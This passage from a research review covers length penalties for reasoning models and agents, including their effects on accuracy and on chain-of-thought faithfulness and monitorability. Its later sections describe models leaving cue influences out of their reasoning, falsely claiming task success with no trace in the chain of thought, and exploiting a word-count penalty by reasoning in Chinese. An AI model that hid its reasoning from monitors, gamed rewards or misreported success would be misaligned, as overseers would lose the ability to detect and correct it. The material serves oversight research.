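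The reference matters as much. With a reference of 0.7, the model's accuracy was always below the reference, so the penalty reached zero within ten steps and responses stayed fairly long. With a reference of 0.5, the penalty rose for about 120 steps and then couldn't come down in time to prevent collapse. The method therefore has the developer choose a reference and a speed instead of a penalty. These are easier to set because the developer can measure the starting accuracy, but a mistake can still ruin the run. All of this evidence comes from one small model.

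### Agents that spend one budget over many turns

An agent works through a task in many turns, for example by writing code, reading the result and writing more. It has to decide how much of its budget to use at each turn, and that budget may count turns or calls to other programs instead of tokens. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues compared eleven training objectives for this setting in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a text-based grid world. The prompt stated the total budget, and the agent saw how much remained after every turn.

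This information barely helped models without the extra training. With 36 turns allowed, the 9-billion-parameter model completed 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget, and the smaller model completed 19%. Training on task success alone helped, but those agents still often exceeded their budgets.

The next table shows five of the rewards. All five give 1 for a success within budget and 0 for a failure within budget, so they differ only in how they treat attempts that go over budget. The example is an attempt that uses 50% more than its budget. The gap is how far a method's share of tasks solved within budget falls below the best method's at each budget, in percentage points, averaged over the budgets.

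| Reward | Success, 50% over | Failure, 50% over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: overspending earns 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Gate-Neg: overspending earns −1 | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Linear-Mag: *DAPO*'s penalty, starting at the budget | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.0 |
| Sigmoid-Gate: a smooth curve with a steeper start | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.8 |
| Dual: half of *DAPO*'s scale plus a learned price | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.25 to −0.75 | 2.9 |

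Dual combines Linear-Mag's penalty with a fixed penalty for any overrun, which training increases at budgets the agent exceeds too often. Linear-Mag alone did badly, probably because it barely penalises small overruns. A success 10% over budget still gets a reward of 0.95, although the test counts it as a failure. Gate did well for a simple rule, but its average reward is exactly the share of tasks solved within budget, so it is trained directly on what the test measures. Its weakness is that it gives no training signal when every attempt in a group exceeds the budget, whereas Dual can still favour the attempts that exceeded it least.

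Gate-Neg usually produced the fewest overspends but solved fewer tasks within budget, because it ranks a failure within budget above a success just over budget. Lamb and colleagues trace this rule to Kimi K3, a 2026 model from Moonshot, which trained a separate expert for each level of effort. They designed Dual to avoid that ranking by capping each of its two penalties at 0.5. LACONIC takes the same precaution by capping $\lambda$.

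Dual's constraint also differs from LACONIC's, which applies to the average. An agent can meet an average budget and still exceed individual limits often, because it can go over on tight requests and stay well under on generous ones. Lamb and colleagues instead limit the *probability* of going over, separately for each budget, which is closer to what a user who sets a limit cares about.

Besides learning when to stop, the 9-billion-parameter agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made more calls to other programs per turn when they had fewer turns. They made about 1.9 calls per turn with 10 turns allowed and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per turn at every budget. All the agents received the same advice to combine calls, so the first three appear to have learned to follow it from the reward.

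Most of the comparisons use a single training run, and the leading rewards are less than a point apart, so their order is uncertain. The gap between them and Linear-Mag is much larger. No reward made agents comply every time, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs an external cutoff.

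## What brevity costs in accuracy

Penalties, caps and token budgets all make responses shorter, but researchers disagree about how much accuracy must be lost as a result. Some argue that a model can drop redundant text without losing accuracy, but that any further cut removes reasoning it sometimes needs. The worked model described earlier, in which each extra token makes a correct answer slightly more likely, is an extreme version of this view. Others argue that most of the reported losses come from poor optimisation and that better training would avoid them.

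Supporters of the second view blame different parts of the training. According to *DRPO* (2025), GRPO can treat a long correct answer as a negative example once the reward includes length. Peng and colleagues blame the way developers mix the length penalty with the correctness reward. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that the design of the penalty matters much less than the algorithm that optimises it.

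### What a fair comparison needs

Both views can be partly right. For any limit on average length, a given model has a best accuracy it could reach with ideal training. The first view is about this best accuracy, which should fall as the limit tightens. The second is about the models researchers have actually trained, which may score far below it.

A looser length limit can't lower the best achievable accuracy, because a model that is free to write more can still give the same shorter answers. So if trained models get less accurate as their responses get longer, training has failed to find the best policy.

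To tell the two views apart, researchers need to compare accuracy at equal length. If two methods produce equally long responses and one gets more answers right, brevity can't explain the difference. They also need hard problems, since shortening has little effect on accuracy when a model can solve a problem with thousands of tokens to spare. They need a well-tuned baseline that had the same training without the length term, because reinforcement learning on maths problems usually raises accuracy by itself, which can hide a loss from shortening.

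### DLER's diagnosis

Liu, Dong and their colleagues at NVIDIA used the simplest length penalty, in which any response longer than 4,000 tokens receives a reward of 0. Earlier projects that used this penalty lost accuracy, and Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to three faults in the optimisation.

A tight length limit affects the advantage calculation by making rewards noisier, because it cuts off many responses that might have been right. Before any training, the average variance of the advantages was 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. Liu and colleagues argue that this biases GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group. They divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead.

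Using the batch's standard deviation instead of the group's matters most for groups with few successes. Under GRPO, which uses the group's, the only successful response in a group of 16 gets 3.9 times the advantage of a successful response in a group where half succeed. With the batch's standard deviation, it gets 1.9 times as much. A tight length limit produces many groups with few successes, so GRPO's updates depend heavily on the few responses that happened to finish within the limit.

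They tested this change alone on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept falling under GRPO. With the batch's standard deviation, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended up about 3% higher than under GRPO, at roughly the same response length. This is good evidence that some of GRPO's accuracy loss was avoidable.

Another fault is entropy collapse, in which the model's choice of tokens becomes too predictable and it stops trying new lines of reasoning. Liu and colleagues link this to clipping, which at a common setting stops an update from pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a fifth. A token at 50% can reach 60%, but one at 1% can reach only 1.2%. Clipping affected about 1% of tokens, but these included many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. When Liu and colleagues raised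 the upper limit, entropy recovered after an initial dip.

The last fault is sparse reward. For nearly half of the problems at the start of training, all 16 responses earned 0, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 were correct for about 40% of the problems. DLER discards both kinds of group and samples more, as DAPO does. With this step, responses shrank quickly and then grew again to use the permitted length, whereas without it they settled at about 2,000 tokens, half of that length.

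Liu and colleagues think the easy problems had pulled the model towards overly short answers. But if every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model has no differences to learn from, so that group should have little direct effect. The step may help mainly because it fills each batch with problems that provide a training signal.

### DLER's results

Training used 40,000 competition problems, and testing used five sets of maths and science problems. The table shows results for the hardest set and one of the easier ones. The third model, a stronger one from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, was trained with a limit of 6,000 tokens.

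| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.8% | 34.4% | 16,916 | 3,551 |
| 1.5B, MATH | 84.3% | 87.0% | 5,500 | 1,652 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 55.4% | 55.6% | 13,241 | 3,230 |
| 7B, MATH | 93.6% | 94.2% | 3,999 | 1,634 |
| Nemotron 8B, AIME 2024 | 66.4% | 63.5% | 9,899 | 3,867 |
| Nemotron 8B, MATH | 95.4% | 95.0% | 3,069 | 1,843 |

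Across all five sets, responses became 77% shorter for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 69% shorter for the 7-billion-parameter one, close to the paper's headline figure of over 70%. Both models became more accurate on every set and beat all the earlier shortening methods in the comparison. On the AIME, the best earlier 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.2% with 5,691 tokens, and DLER matched that accuracy with 43% fewer.

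These results show that the original models wrote a lot of unnecessary text. The length limit may still have lowered accuracy, but we can't tell without a run that used the same recipe and no limit. In the GR3 experiments described earlier, plain GRPO gained almost 5 points on the 2024 AIME with what appears to be the same 7-billion-parameter model, while DLER gained 0.2. The training data and settings differed, so this is only a rough guide to what DLER's recipe might have scored without the limit.

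The Nemotron model lost 2.9 points on the AIME, slightly less than one problem out of 30. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to public training problems being too easy for a model this strong. To recover the lost accuracy, they kept the largest quarter of the weight changes from training, multiplied them by 0.7 and added them to the original model. This brought the AIME score back to 66.7%. The responses also became 30% longer, though still only half their original length, so some of the recovery may come from the extra reasoning.

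Liu and colleagues also combined their recipe with several other length rewards, including L1-Max. One of these, Laser, gave higher accuracy with their recipe than in its creators' released models, at a similar or shorter length. Once they had fixed the optimisation, though, no reward produced answers that were both shorter and more accurate than the others. They write that "a trade-off always exists", but find that answers can get much shorter than earlier results had suggested before accuracy falls.

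The accuracy lost to a length penalty may depend on the penalty's design. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a fixed penalty for every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on the AIME. Spreading a total penalty evenly over the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4% across the paper's benchmarks with 4,676 tokens. The paper's own method reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens.

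### A sweep of penalty strengths

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* includes the baseline missing from *DLER*, a version of every model trained without a length penalty. Researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo trained many versions of three small models, changing only the length control between versions of the same model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, they varied the strength of three methods: Arora and Zanette's reward, ALP and DRPO. For two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, they varied only ALP.

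In many settings, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, the best penalised version of the 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalised version scored 19.5% with over 12,000. A moderate penalty can therefore improve accuracy, but for the smaller Qwen3 model, the unpenalised version matched or slightly beat the best penalised one.

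On the 2025 AIME, the hardest test in the study, however, the accuracy of both Qwen3 models kept rising with length across the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the smaller model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger one. The Tokyo team suggest that even their longest responses were shorter than the best length for these problems. This is what the first view predicts for hard problems.

To find out why very short and very long responses are less accurate, the team sampled 16 or 64 responses per problem and identified the most common answer. Among very short responses, the answers varied widely, and the most common one was often wrong. Among very long responses, the most common answer was right more often, but individual responses deviated from it. For example, if 30 of 64 responses are right and the other 34 give many different wrong answers, the most common answer is right, but a response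 picked at random has only a 47% chance of being right.

The fall at long lengths remained when the team doubled the test limit to 64,000 tokens, so truncation doesn't explain it. The shortest versions processed fewer tokens in training, but that doesn't fully explain their poor results, because they also did worse when every version had the same computing time.

DLER's diagnosis accounts for only part of this pattern. The Tokyo team discarded groups with equal rewards and made one update per batch, so clipping had almost no effect. They used GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which may have made the short versions worse than necessary. But accuracy still peaked at an intermediate length with Arora and Zanette's method, which the team describes without that division, and with DRPO, which gives every correct answer a positive training signal regardless of length.

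### A larger model that lost accuracy

Zhang and colleagues compared a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 2025 AIME with ART, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained with a length penalty. They also shortened both models' responses without further training. To do this, they used their length model, which predicts how much of a response remains, and raised the probability of tokens that it predicted would lead to a shorter response.

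| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.00% | 6,595 |
| Original model, steered | 54.17% | 5,611 |
| ART | 51.25% | 5,599 |
| ART, steered | 46.25% | 4,949 |

ART used 15% fewer tokens than the original model and lost 8.75 points of accuracy. Steering the original model to the same length, without changing any weights, lowered accuracy by 5.83 points. This gives the first view some support, since two very different ways of shortening the responses both lowered accuracy. The remaining 2.92 points favour the second view, because ART did worse than the steered model at equal length.

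One checkpoint can't show that the length penalty caused the loss. No version of ART had the same training without the penalty, so the training data or another setting might have caused it. The percentages are also consistent with 240 attempts, eight at each of 30 problems. ART would then have 21 fewer correct attempts than the original model and only seven fewer than the steered one, and a difference of seven could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues claim only that steering works with ART, not that it is generally better than training with a length penalty.

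The contrast with DLER may arise partly because this larger model probably had less redundant text to cut. DLER's 7-billion-parameter model initially used over 13,000 tokens per AIME problem, twice as many as the larger model used on the following year's competition.

The better results with higher length caps in the ScaleRL and *UloRL* experiments, described earlier, also point to a cost on hard problems.

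### Why correct answers are shorter on average

Correct answers are usually much shorter than wrong ones. In the table Fatemi and colleagues compiled, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model averaged 6,953 tokens for correct answers on the 2024 AIME and 14,576 for wrong ones. Differences in problem difficulty, discussed earlier, are enough to produce a gap this large.

Suppose half the problems are easy, with responses that average 3,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other half are hard, with responses that average 12,000 tokens and are right 20% of the time. Suppose too that length doesn't affect accuracy on any given problem. Across all problems, correct responses then average about 4,600 tokens and wrong ones 11,000.

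Wrong answers would still be much longer on average than correct ones even if longer reasoning helped on the hard problems. If correct answers to the hard problems averaged 14,000 tokens and wrong ones 11,500, the averages across all problems would be 5,000 for correct answers and about 10,600 for wrong ones. A developer who shortened responses because of this gap would make the model worse at the hard problems.

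Fatemi and colleagues trained two models on eight maths problems, which made the models' responses much shorter but lowered their accuracy by 1.2 to 3.2 points on all three maths benchmarks. Average accuracy over four benchmarks still rose slightly, because accuracy on the fourth, a set of multiple-choice science and engineering questions, rose by 12.5 points for the smaller model and 7.4 for the larger. The training penalised responses without a boxed answer, so part of that gain may come from better formatting.

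### Short and long attempts at the same question

Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 responses per question from four models with 32 to 670 billion parameters. They excluded unfinished responses, then compared the shortest, a random one and the longest. The table shows average accuracy on three maths competitions.

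| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Shorter responses to the same question are more often right, even in a very large model, but the advantage is less consistent outside mathematics. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the largest model's shortest responses were right 75.8% of the time and randomly chosen ones 76.2%. When Hassid and colleagues split the questions into thirds by difficulty, correct answers in the hardest third of GPQA were no shorter than wrong ones for any model, and slightly longer for three. Harder questions also needed more reasoning, up to 2.9 times as many tokens as easy ones.

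Even if wrong responses to a question are longer than correct responses to the same question, that doesn't show that a length penalty would help. A response may be long because the model made a mistake early and then generated thousands of tokens trying to recover, and making it stop sooner wouldn't repair the mistake. In the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, wrong responses to maths problems contained an average of 352 expressions such as "wait" and "alternatively", compared with 95 in correct ones.

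Hassid and colleagues tested the effect more directly by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions, using either the shortest, a random or the longest of ten responses to each. Training on the shortest responses gave 57.9% on the maths competitions, compared with 56.3% for random responses and 56.0% for the longest. This supports the idea that shorter examples can be better to learn from, but the model's reasoning was only 6% shorter than with random examples, so the result is little evidence about cuts of 50% or more.

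Responses can also be too short for a given question. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) sorted DeepSeek-R1's attempts at individual AIME problems by length and reported that, on several problems, accuracy rose with length to a maximum and then fell. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar peak across many questions. They sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models and measured each response's length relative to the correct responses to the same question.

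On questions that the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of a correct response and fell for shorter and longer responses. Length made little difference on easier and harder questions, partly because accuracy has little room to vary when the model nearly always or almost never succeeds. The pattern still suggests that a length penalty helps or hurts mostly on questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

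### Results on 2026 competition problems

He and colleagues also trained models with a plain length penalty, which applied to both right and wrong answers. A 4-billion-parameter model's responses first got shorter without losing accuracy. Later, its wrong responses grew longer again and training deteriorated. They suspect that continued pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. A developer who tested only the late checkpoint might blame brevity for a loss of accuracy that better training could have avoided.

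The paper's own method, CARE, decides for each question whether to reward shorter or longer responses. It sorts the question's 16 responses by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. If the shorter half is more accurate, longer responses lose reward. If the longer half is more accurate, they gain reward, and if the halves tie, length has no effect. The comparison is noisy. When the full group showed a preference, a random eight of the 16 responses showed the same preference only about 74% of the time.

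The table compares CARE with GRPO trained on the same problems without a length term. HMMT is another mathematics competition for school students.

| Model and test | GRPO | CARE | GRPO tokens | CARE tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AIME 2026 | 52.6% | 55.6% | 8,657 | 7,817 |
| 4B, HMMT 2026 | 26.0% | 28.6% | 10,113 | 8,736 |
| 8B, AIME 2025 | 55.4% | 53.9% | 10,030 | 9,166 |
| 8B, AIME 2026 | 56.5% | 58.9% | 9,247 | 8,549 |
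| 8B, HMMT 2026 | 32.1% | 32.7% | 11,186 | 10,311 |

On hard problems, CARE's responses were usually more accurate as well as shorter than those of a baseline with the same training. This is better evidence for the second view than a comparison with the untrained model would be. However, the reductions in length were modest, at 8% to 14%. The baseline also had some pressure to be brief, because training used a cap of 6,144 tokens. The tests limited responses to 16,384 tokens, which favours whichever method finishes sooner. Testing with a higher limit would show how much of CARE's advantage comes from better reasoning.

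Most of these comparisons use mathematics, and most of the trained models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The Tokyo team found the same rise and fall on two programming benchmarks, but with only one small model. In the experiments described earlier, Lamb and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the agent stayed within its budget. This measure combines the agent's ability with its compliance, so the effect of brevity on agents' accuracy is harder to judge from their results.

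### Using the saved tokens for more attempts

A small loss in accuracy per response may not matter if the user can generate more responses. DLER's 7-billion-parameter model generated 256 responses to an AIME problem in about 85 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 processor, while the original model took about 93 seconds to generate one. At least one of the 256 responses was correct on 83% of the problems. To benefit, the user needs a way to recognise the correct response, such as a set of tests for a program.

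A user can sample several responses and take the most common answer, which is a majority vote. Hassid and colleagues found that, when one unchanged model answered maths problems, a vote among the first three responses to finish was more accurate than a vote among all of them for the same number of tokens. But when the Tokyo team compared models with different length penalties, majority votes were right more often for the models that wrote longer responses. A penalty that makes single responses more accurate could therefore make a majority vote less accurate.

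## What shorter reasoning does to its readability

People read a model's chain of thought to find out how it reached an answer. Developers also use other models, called monitors, to check it for signs of cheating or bias. A length penalty could remove the sentences needed for both purposes, even if it leaves accuracy unchanged.

### Why training might leave steps unwritten

A language model does some of its work inside the network, in the calculations that produce each token, and the rest in writing, by producing an intermediate result and reading it back. A length penalty reduces the reward for every written token but not for calculation inside the network. If the model can do a step equally well either way, it earns a higher total reward by leaving the step unwritten.

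In the parity experiment described earlier, the model that started from a late checkpoint learned to give correct products in short responses. It must have done some of the multiplication inside the network, so some intermediate results that affected the answer never appeared in the text.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI generalize the argument. They expect that, in principle, reinforcement learning with a length penalty teaches a model to suppress any information it doesn't need to write down to reach its answer. An admission such as "most colleagues chose A, so I'll say A" rarely makes the answer more likely to be right. If the admission takes 30 tokens and the penalty is 0.00005 per token, as in earlier examples, writing it lowers the reward by 0.0015. With a task reward of +1 or −1, the best policy includes the admission only if it raises the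 chance of a correct answer by at least 0.075 percentage points.

But the pressure to remove one short sentence is weak. In the earlier group of four correct responses of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, cutting 30 tokens from one response raises its group-relative advantage by at most 0.01. Cutting a 1,000-token detour has a far larger effect, so training is likely to remove long, useless passages well before it removes a brief admission.

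A model can't leave all of its reasoning unwritten, because its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do in a row before it has to write something down. Hard problems therefore require some written reasoning, while easy decisions may not appear in the text at all. Guan and colleagues tested models on tasks that were impossible because tools had failed or information was missing. Some responses falsely claimed success with no sign of the lie in the chain of thought, probably because a lie that simple takes no written reasoning.

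### What can disappear from the text

The code that applies a length penalty counts tokens regardless of their content. The table shows an invented chain of thought and three ways to shorten it. The chain of thought is for a medical question whose prompt mentions what most colleagues believe.

| Version | Chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Original | Fever and rash suggest measles. Let me check again: fever, rash, so measles. But most colleagues say rubella, so I'll answer rubella. |
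| Repetition removed | Fever and rash suggest measles. But most colleagues say rubella, so I'll answer rubella. |
| Denser wording | fever+rash→measles; colleagues→rubella; ans rubella |
| Influence left out | Fever and rash fit rubella. |

All four versions give the same answer and earn the same task reward, so the length penalty favours the shortest version, which hides the real reason for the answer.

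A reader loses nothing when the model cuts repetition. Denser wording keeps the information, but only a reader who can decode it can use it. Guan and colleagues note that a chain of thought in French is no use to a monitor that can't read French, even if every step is there. They add that ordinary language isn't the most compact way to store information, so a length limit could push a model towards a private shorthand. OpenAI's published reasoning excerpts already leave out words such as "the" and "is" in places, but they don't show whether a length penalty caused this. A language-consistency reward, like the one used for DeepSeek-R1, discourages a model from switching languages but not from using shorthand. If the model leaves out something that influenced its answer, even a skilled reader can't recover it from the text.

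Token counts can't distinguish between these outcomes, so researchers have to test how much a reader can still learn.

### How researchers measure it

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed tests, which measure two properties of the chain of thought.

*Faithfulness* is how well the chain of thought reflects what determines the model's answers. Nobody can observe this directly, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues test whether the text helps a reader predict the model's behaviour. They show another model, the predictor, a question and the answer that the tested model gave. The predictor then has to guess how the tested model will answer a similar question. For example, the first question may ask whether a patient has diabetes, and the second may describe a patient who differs only in genetic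 risk. The predictor guesses once without the chain of thought for the first question and once with it. If its accuracy is $a_{\text{no}}$ without the text and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the faithfulness score is

$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}.$$

For Qwen3-8B before any length training, the chain of thought raised accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%. This is a gain of 9.5 points out of a possible 31.7, which gives a score of 29.8%.

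*Monitorability* is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. To measure it, Lewis-Lim and colleagues add to the prompt a cue that favours one answer. A monitor then reads the chain of thought and judges whether the cue influenced the model. The method comes from Guan and colleagues.

Scoring the monitor is harder than it sounds, because the model might have given the cued answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer 50% of the time with the cue and 20% of the time without it. At least 30 of every 50 cued answers, or 60%, must then be due to the cue. A monitor that flags 60% or more of the cued answers gets full marks for detection, and one that flags 45% gets 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The final score is

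$$\text{detection}\times\sqrt{\text{TNR}_{0}\cdot\text{TNR}_{1}},$$

where $\text{TNR}_0$ is the share of responses without the cue that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, and $\text{TNR}_1$ is the same share for responses that had the cue but gave a different answer. If these shares are 0.96 and 0.94, the monitor scores about 0.71. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

A chain of thought can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, it may mention that a user's opinion influenced the answer, yet give reasons that are of little help in predicting the model's next answer.

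### Three length methods on three models

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with three methods from earlier sections: *ThinkPrune*'s cap, L1's exact length target and Kimi k1.5's reward for being shorter than the other responses. They tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which gives five settings to compare with each base model, or 15 in total.

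The training used GRPO on 2,223 competition maths problems, but the faithfulness tests used seven tasks quite different from these. Six involve predicting something about a person, such as whether an employee will leave, and the seventh is to choose whom a self-driving car should spare.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The table shows five of the 15 settings, including three where faithfulness didn't fall. Consistency is the share of ten repeated answers to a question that match the model's most common answer.

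| Model and method | Reasoning shortened by | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Kimi's reward | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, *ThinkPrune* | 42% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| Olmo3-7B, *ThinkPrune* | 29% | 38.4% | 38.5% | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, Kimi's reward | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% | 89.1% | 84.9% |
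| Olmo3-7B, L1 at 1,000 tokens | about 70% | 38.4% | 21.3% | 91.9% | 84.4% |

The first row shows that a model's reasoning can be cut by almost two thirds without becoming a worse guide to the model's decisions. The other rows suggest that length isn't the main cause of the losses. Across all 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

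### Why less consistent answers lower faithfulness

If a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40%, no explanation lets a reader predict a single answer with more than 60% accuracy. Lewis-Lim and colleagues calculated this ceiling for each model by assuming a predictor that always guesses the model's most common answer.

Training with Kimi's reward lowered Qwen3-4B's faithfulness score from 32.7% to 23.0% and the ceiling on that score from 64.0% to 49.2%. The original model had reached about 51% of its ceiling. The same fraction of the lower ceiling would be 25.1%, so about four fifths of the drop in the score comes from the model being less predictable. By the same calculation, lower predictability explains more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell.

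The other three settings all use Qwen3-4B. With L1 at 512 and 1,000 tokens, inconsistency explains only about a quarter of the loss, and most of the loss remains after allowing for the lower ceiling. This fits the concern about missing reasoning much better.

The faithfulness score fell most on the diabetes task, from 76.7% to 11.8%. The original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and its chain of thought identified glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. Its chain of thought still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers tracked glucose levels less reliably.

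On other tasks, training made the answers more consistent. After L1 training, Qwen3-4B's consistency on a bank marketing task rose from about 75% to 83–85%, and its faithfulness score rose by about 20 points.

A reader most needs the explanation when a small change in the question changes the answer. In these cases, reading the chain of thought lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points even before training. For example, Olmo3-7B answered no for a patient with low genetic risk and yes for an otherwise identical patient with medium risk. In its reasoning about the first patient, the model disregarded genetic risk and based the answer on glucose. All three predictors that read this reasoning got the second answer wrong, while all three that hadn't read it got it right. After length training, the chain of thought lowered accuracy on such cases by another 3 to 8 points in ten of the 15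 settings.

This is the best evidence in the experiment that shorter reasoning leaves out something important. But the original model's full-length text already misstated the role of genetic risk, so a length penalty can't be the only cause of such errors.

### Cues that survive in shorter reasoning

To test monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues used two kinds of cue. One tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model had to help with a decision, and its prompt or a tool's output revealed the user's views, either in a short profile or through material such as emails and browsing history. The other cue, a sentence added to a medical question, presented a wrong option as what most colleagues believe or what doctors most often diagnose. The monitor, a DeepSeek model, saw only the chain of thought.

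Sycophancy stayed visible even in reasoning that was up to 70% shorter, and no trained model's score fell by more than 0.08. The shortest chains of thought still opened with a summary of the user's profile and connected it to the answer. This fits the earlier calculation, because a sentence about the user's views takes few tokens, so removing it would barely reduce the length penalty.

Most settings also lowered the score on the medical cues by 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with a target of 512 tokens, which lowered it by more than 0.2 on all three models. For Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

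The cue's influence disappeared from the reasoning in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40% of responses that gave the cued answer, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often still mentioned the cue but treated it as confirmation of a medical argument, for example by writing that the colleagues were correct. The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%. A monitor that searched only for a mention of the colleagues would catch these responses, but it would also flag a model that had worked out the answer itself and then noticed that the colleagues agreed.

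Lewis-Lim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between the loss and how far training had compressed the reasoning relative to the base model. Short reasoning did not always cause the loss. After *ThinkPrune*, Qwen3-8B wrote shorter chains of thought than Olmo3-7B did at its 512-token target, but it scored 0.83 against Olmo3-7B's 0.49. A developer therefore can't rely on a universal minimum length to keep reasoning monitorable.

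Compression may not be the full explanation either. On a separate set of general-knowledge questions, Kimi's reward shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by 81% and L1 at 512 tokens shortened it by 75%, yet L1 had the large loss on medical cues. The reductions might differ on the medical questions. The L1 models also became much worse at the task they trained on. At 512 tokens, they solved 68% to 69% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 89% to 92% before training, while Kimi's reward kept accuracy at 90% or 91%. The L1 version of Olmo3-7B hadn't learned to follow the length targets well, since it wrote about 1,400 tokens when the prompt asked for 3,000. Some of the damage may come from poor training rather than brevity.

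Monitorability also doesn't measure how often a cue succeeds. Training with Kimi's reward raised the effect of the "doctors most often diagnose" cue on Olmo3-7B from 25 to 39 percentage points. If a monitor caught 80% of the influenced answers both before and after training, the ones it missed would still rise from 5% to about 8% of all answers. The trained models were no more sycophantic than the originals.

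The experiment has important limits. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and only on maths problems. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, so training all the weights might have larger effects. They compared each trained model with its base model rather than with a version trained the same way without length pressure, so reinforcement learning on maths might account for some of the changes. They also didn't test agents on long tasks, where monitoring may matter most, because even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't reliably complete the available tests.

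### Other experiments with length penalties

In *Reasoning Under Pressure*, MacDermott, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured whether a monitor could use a model's reasoning to predict a hidden variable known to the researchers. After controlling for accuracy, they found no consistent effect from length penalties. This control matters because a penalty can make a model worse at its task, and confused reasoning is hard to monitor even if the model leaves nothing out. However, Lewis-Lim and colleagues recount that some models trained with a penalty on word count learned to exploit the reward while reasoning in Chinese, perhaps because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words and a simple counter would miss most of them.

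Lewis-Lim and colleagues also cite a contrary result. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (2026), Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this on toy tasks with a penalty on reasoning beyond a fixed length. Each project tested only one kind of length penalty, so their results may differ because of the penalties as well as the tasks. Together with the results on sycophancy and medical cues, these findings suggest that a length penalty can hide an influence but often doesn't.

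### Why the effect of thinking longer is different

Guan and colleagues ran 13 kinds of evaluation on OpenAI's models and several others at different levels of reasoning effort. They found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Monitors that saw the chain of thought also did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and answers.

This comparison suggests, but doesn't establish, that a length penalty would make models harder to monitor. At low effort, a model may write fewer steps because it does less reasoning. A length penalty can reward it for doing the same reasoning and writing less of it down, which could make it much harder to monitor than the comparison suggests. The penalty could also remove only repetition, in which case the comparison would overstate the harm. The sycophancy results are an example of this.

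DeepSeek-V4's effort levels, described earlier, would allow a more relevant comparison because their length penalties differ, although their context windows differ too.

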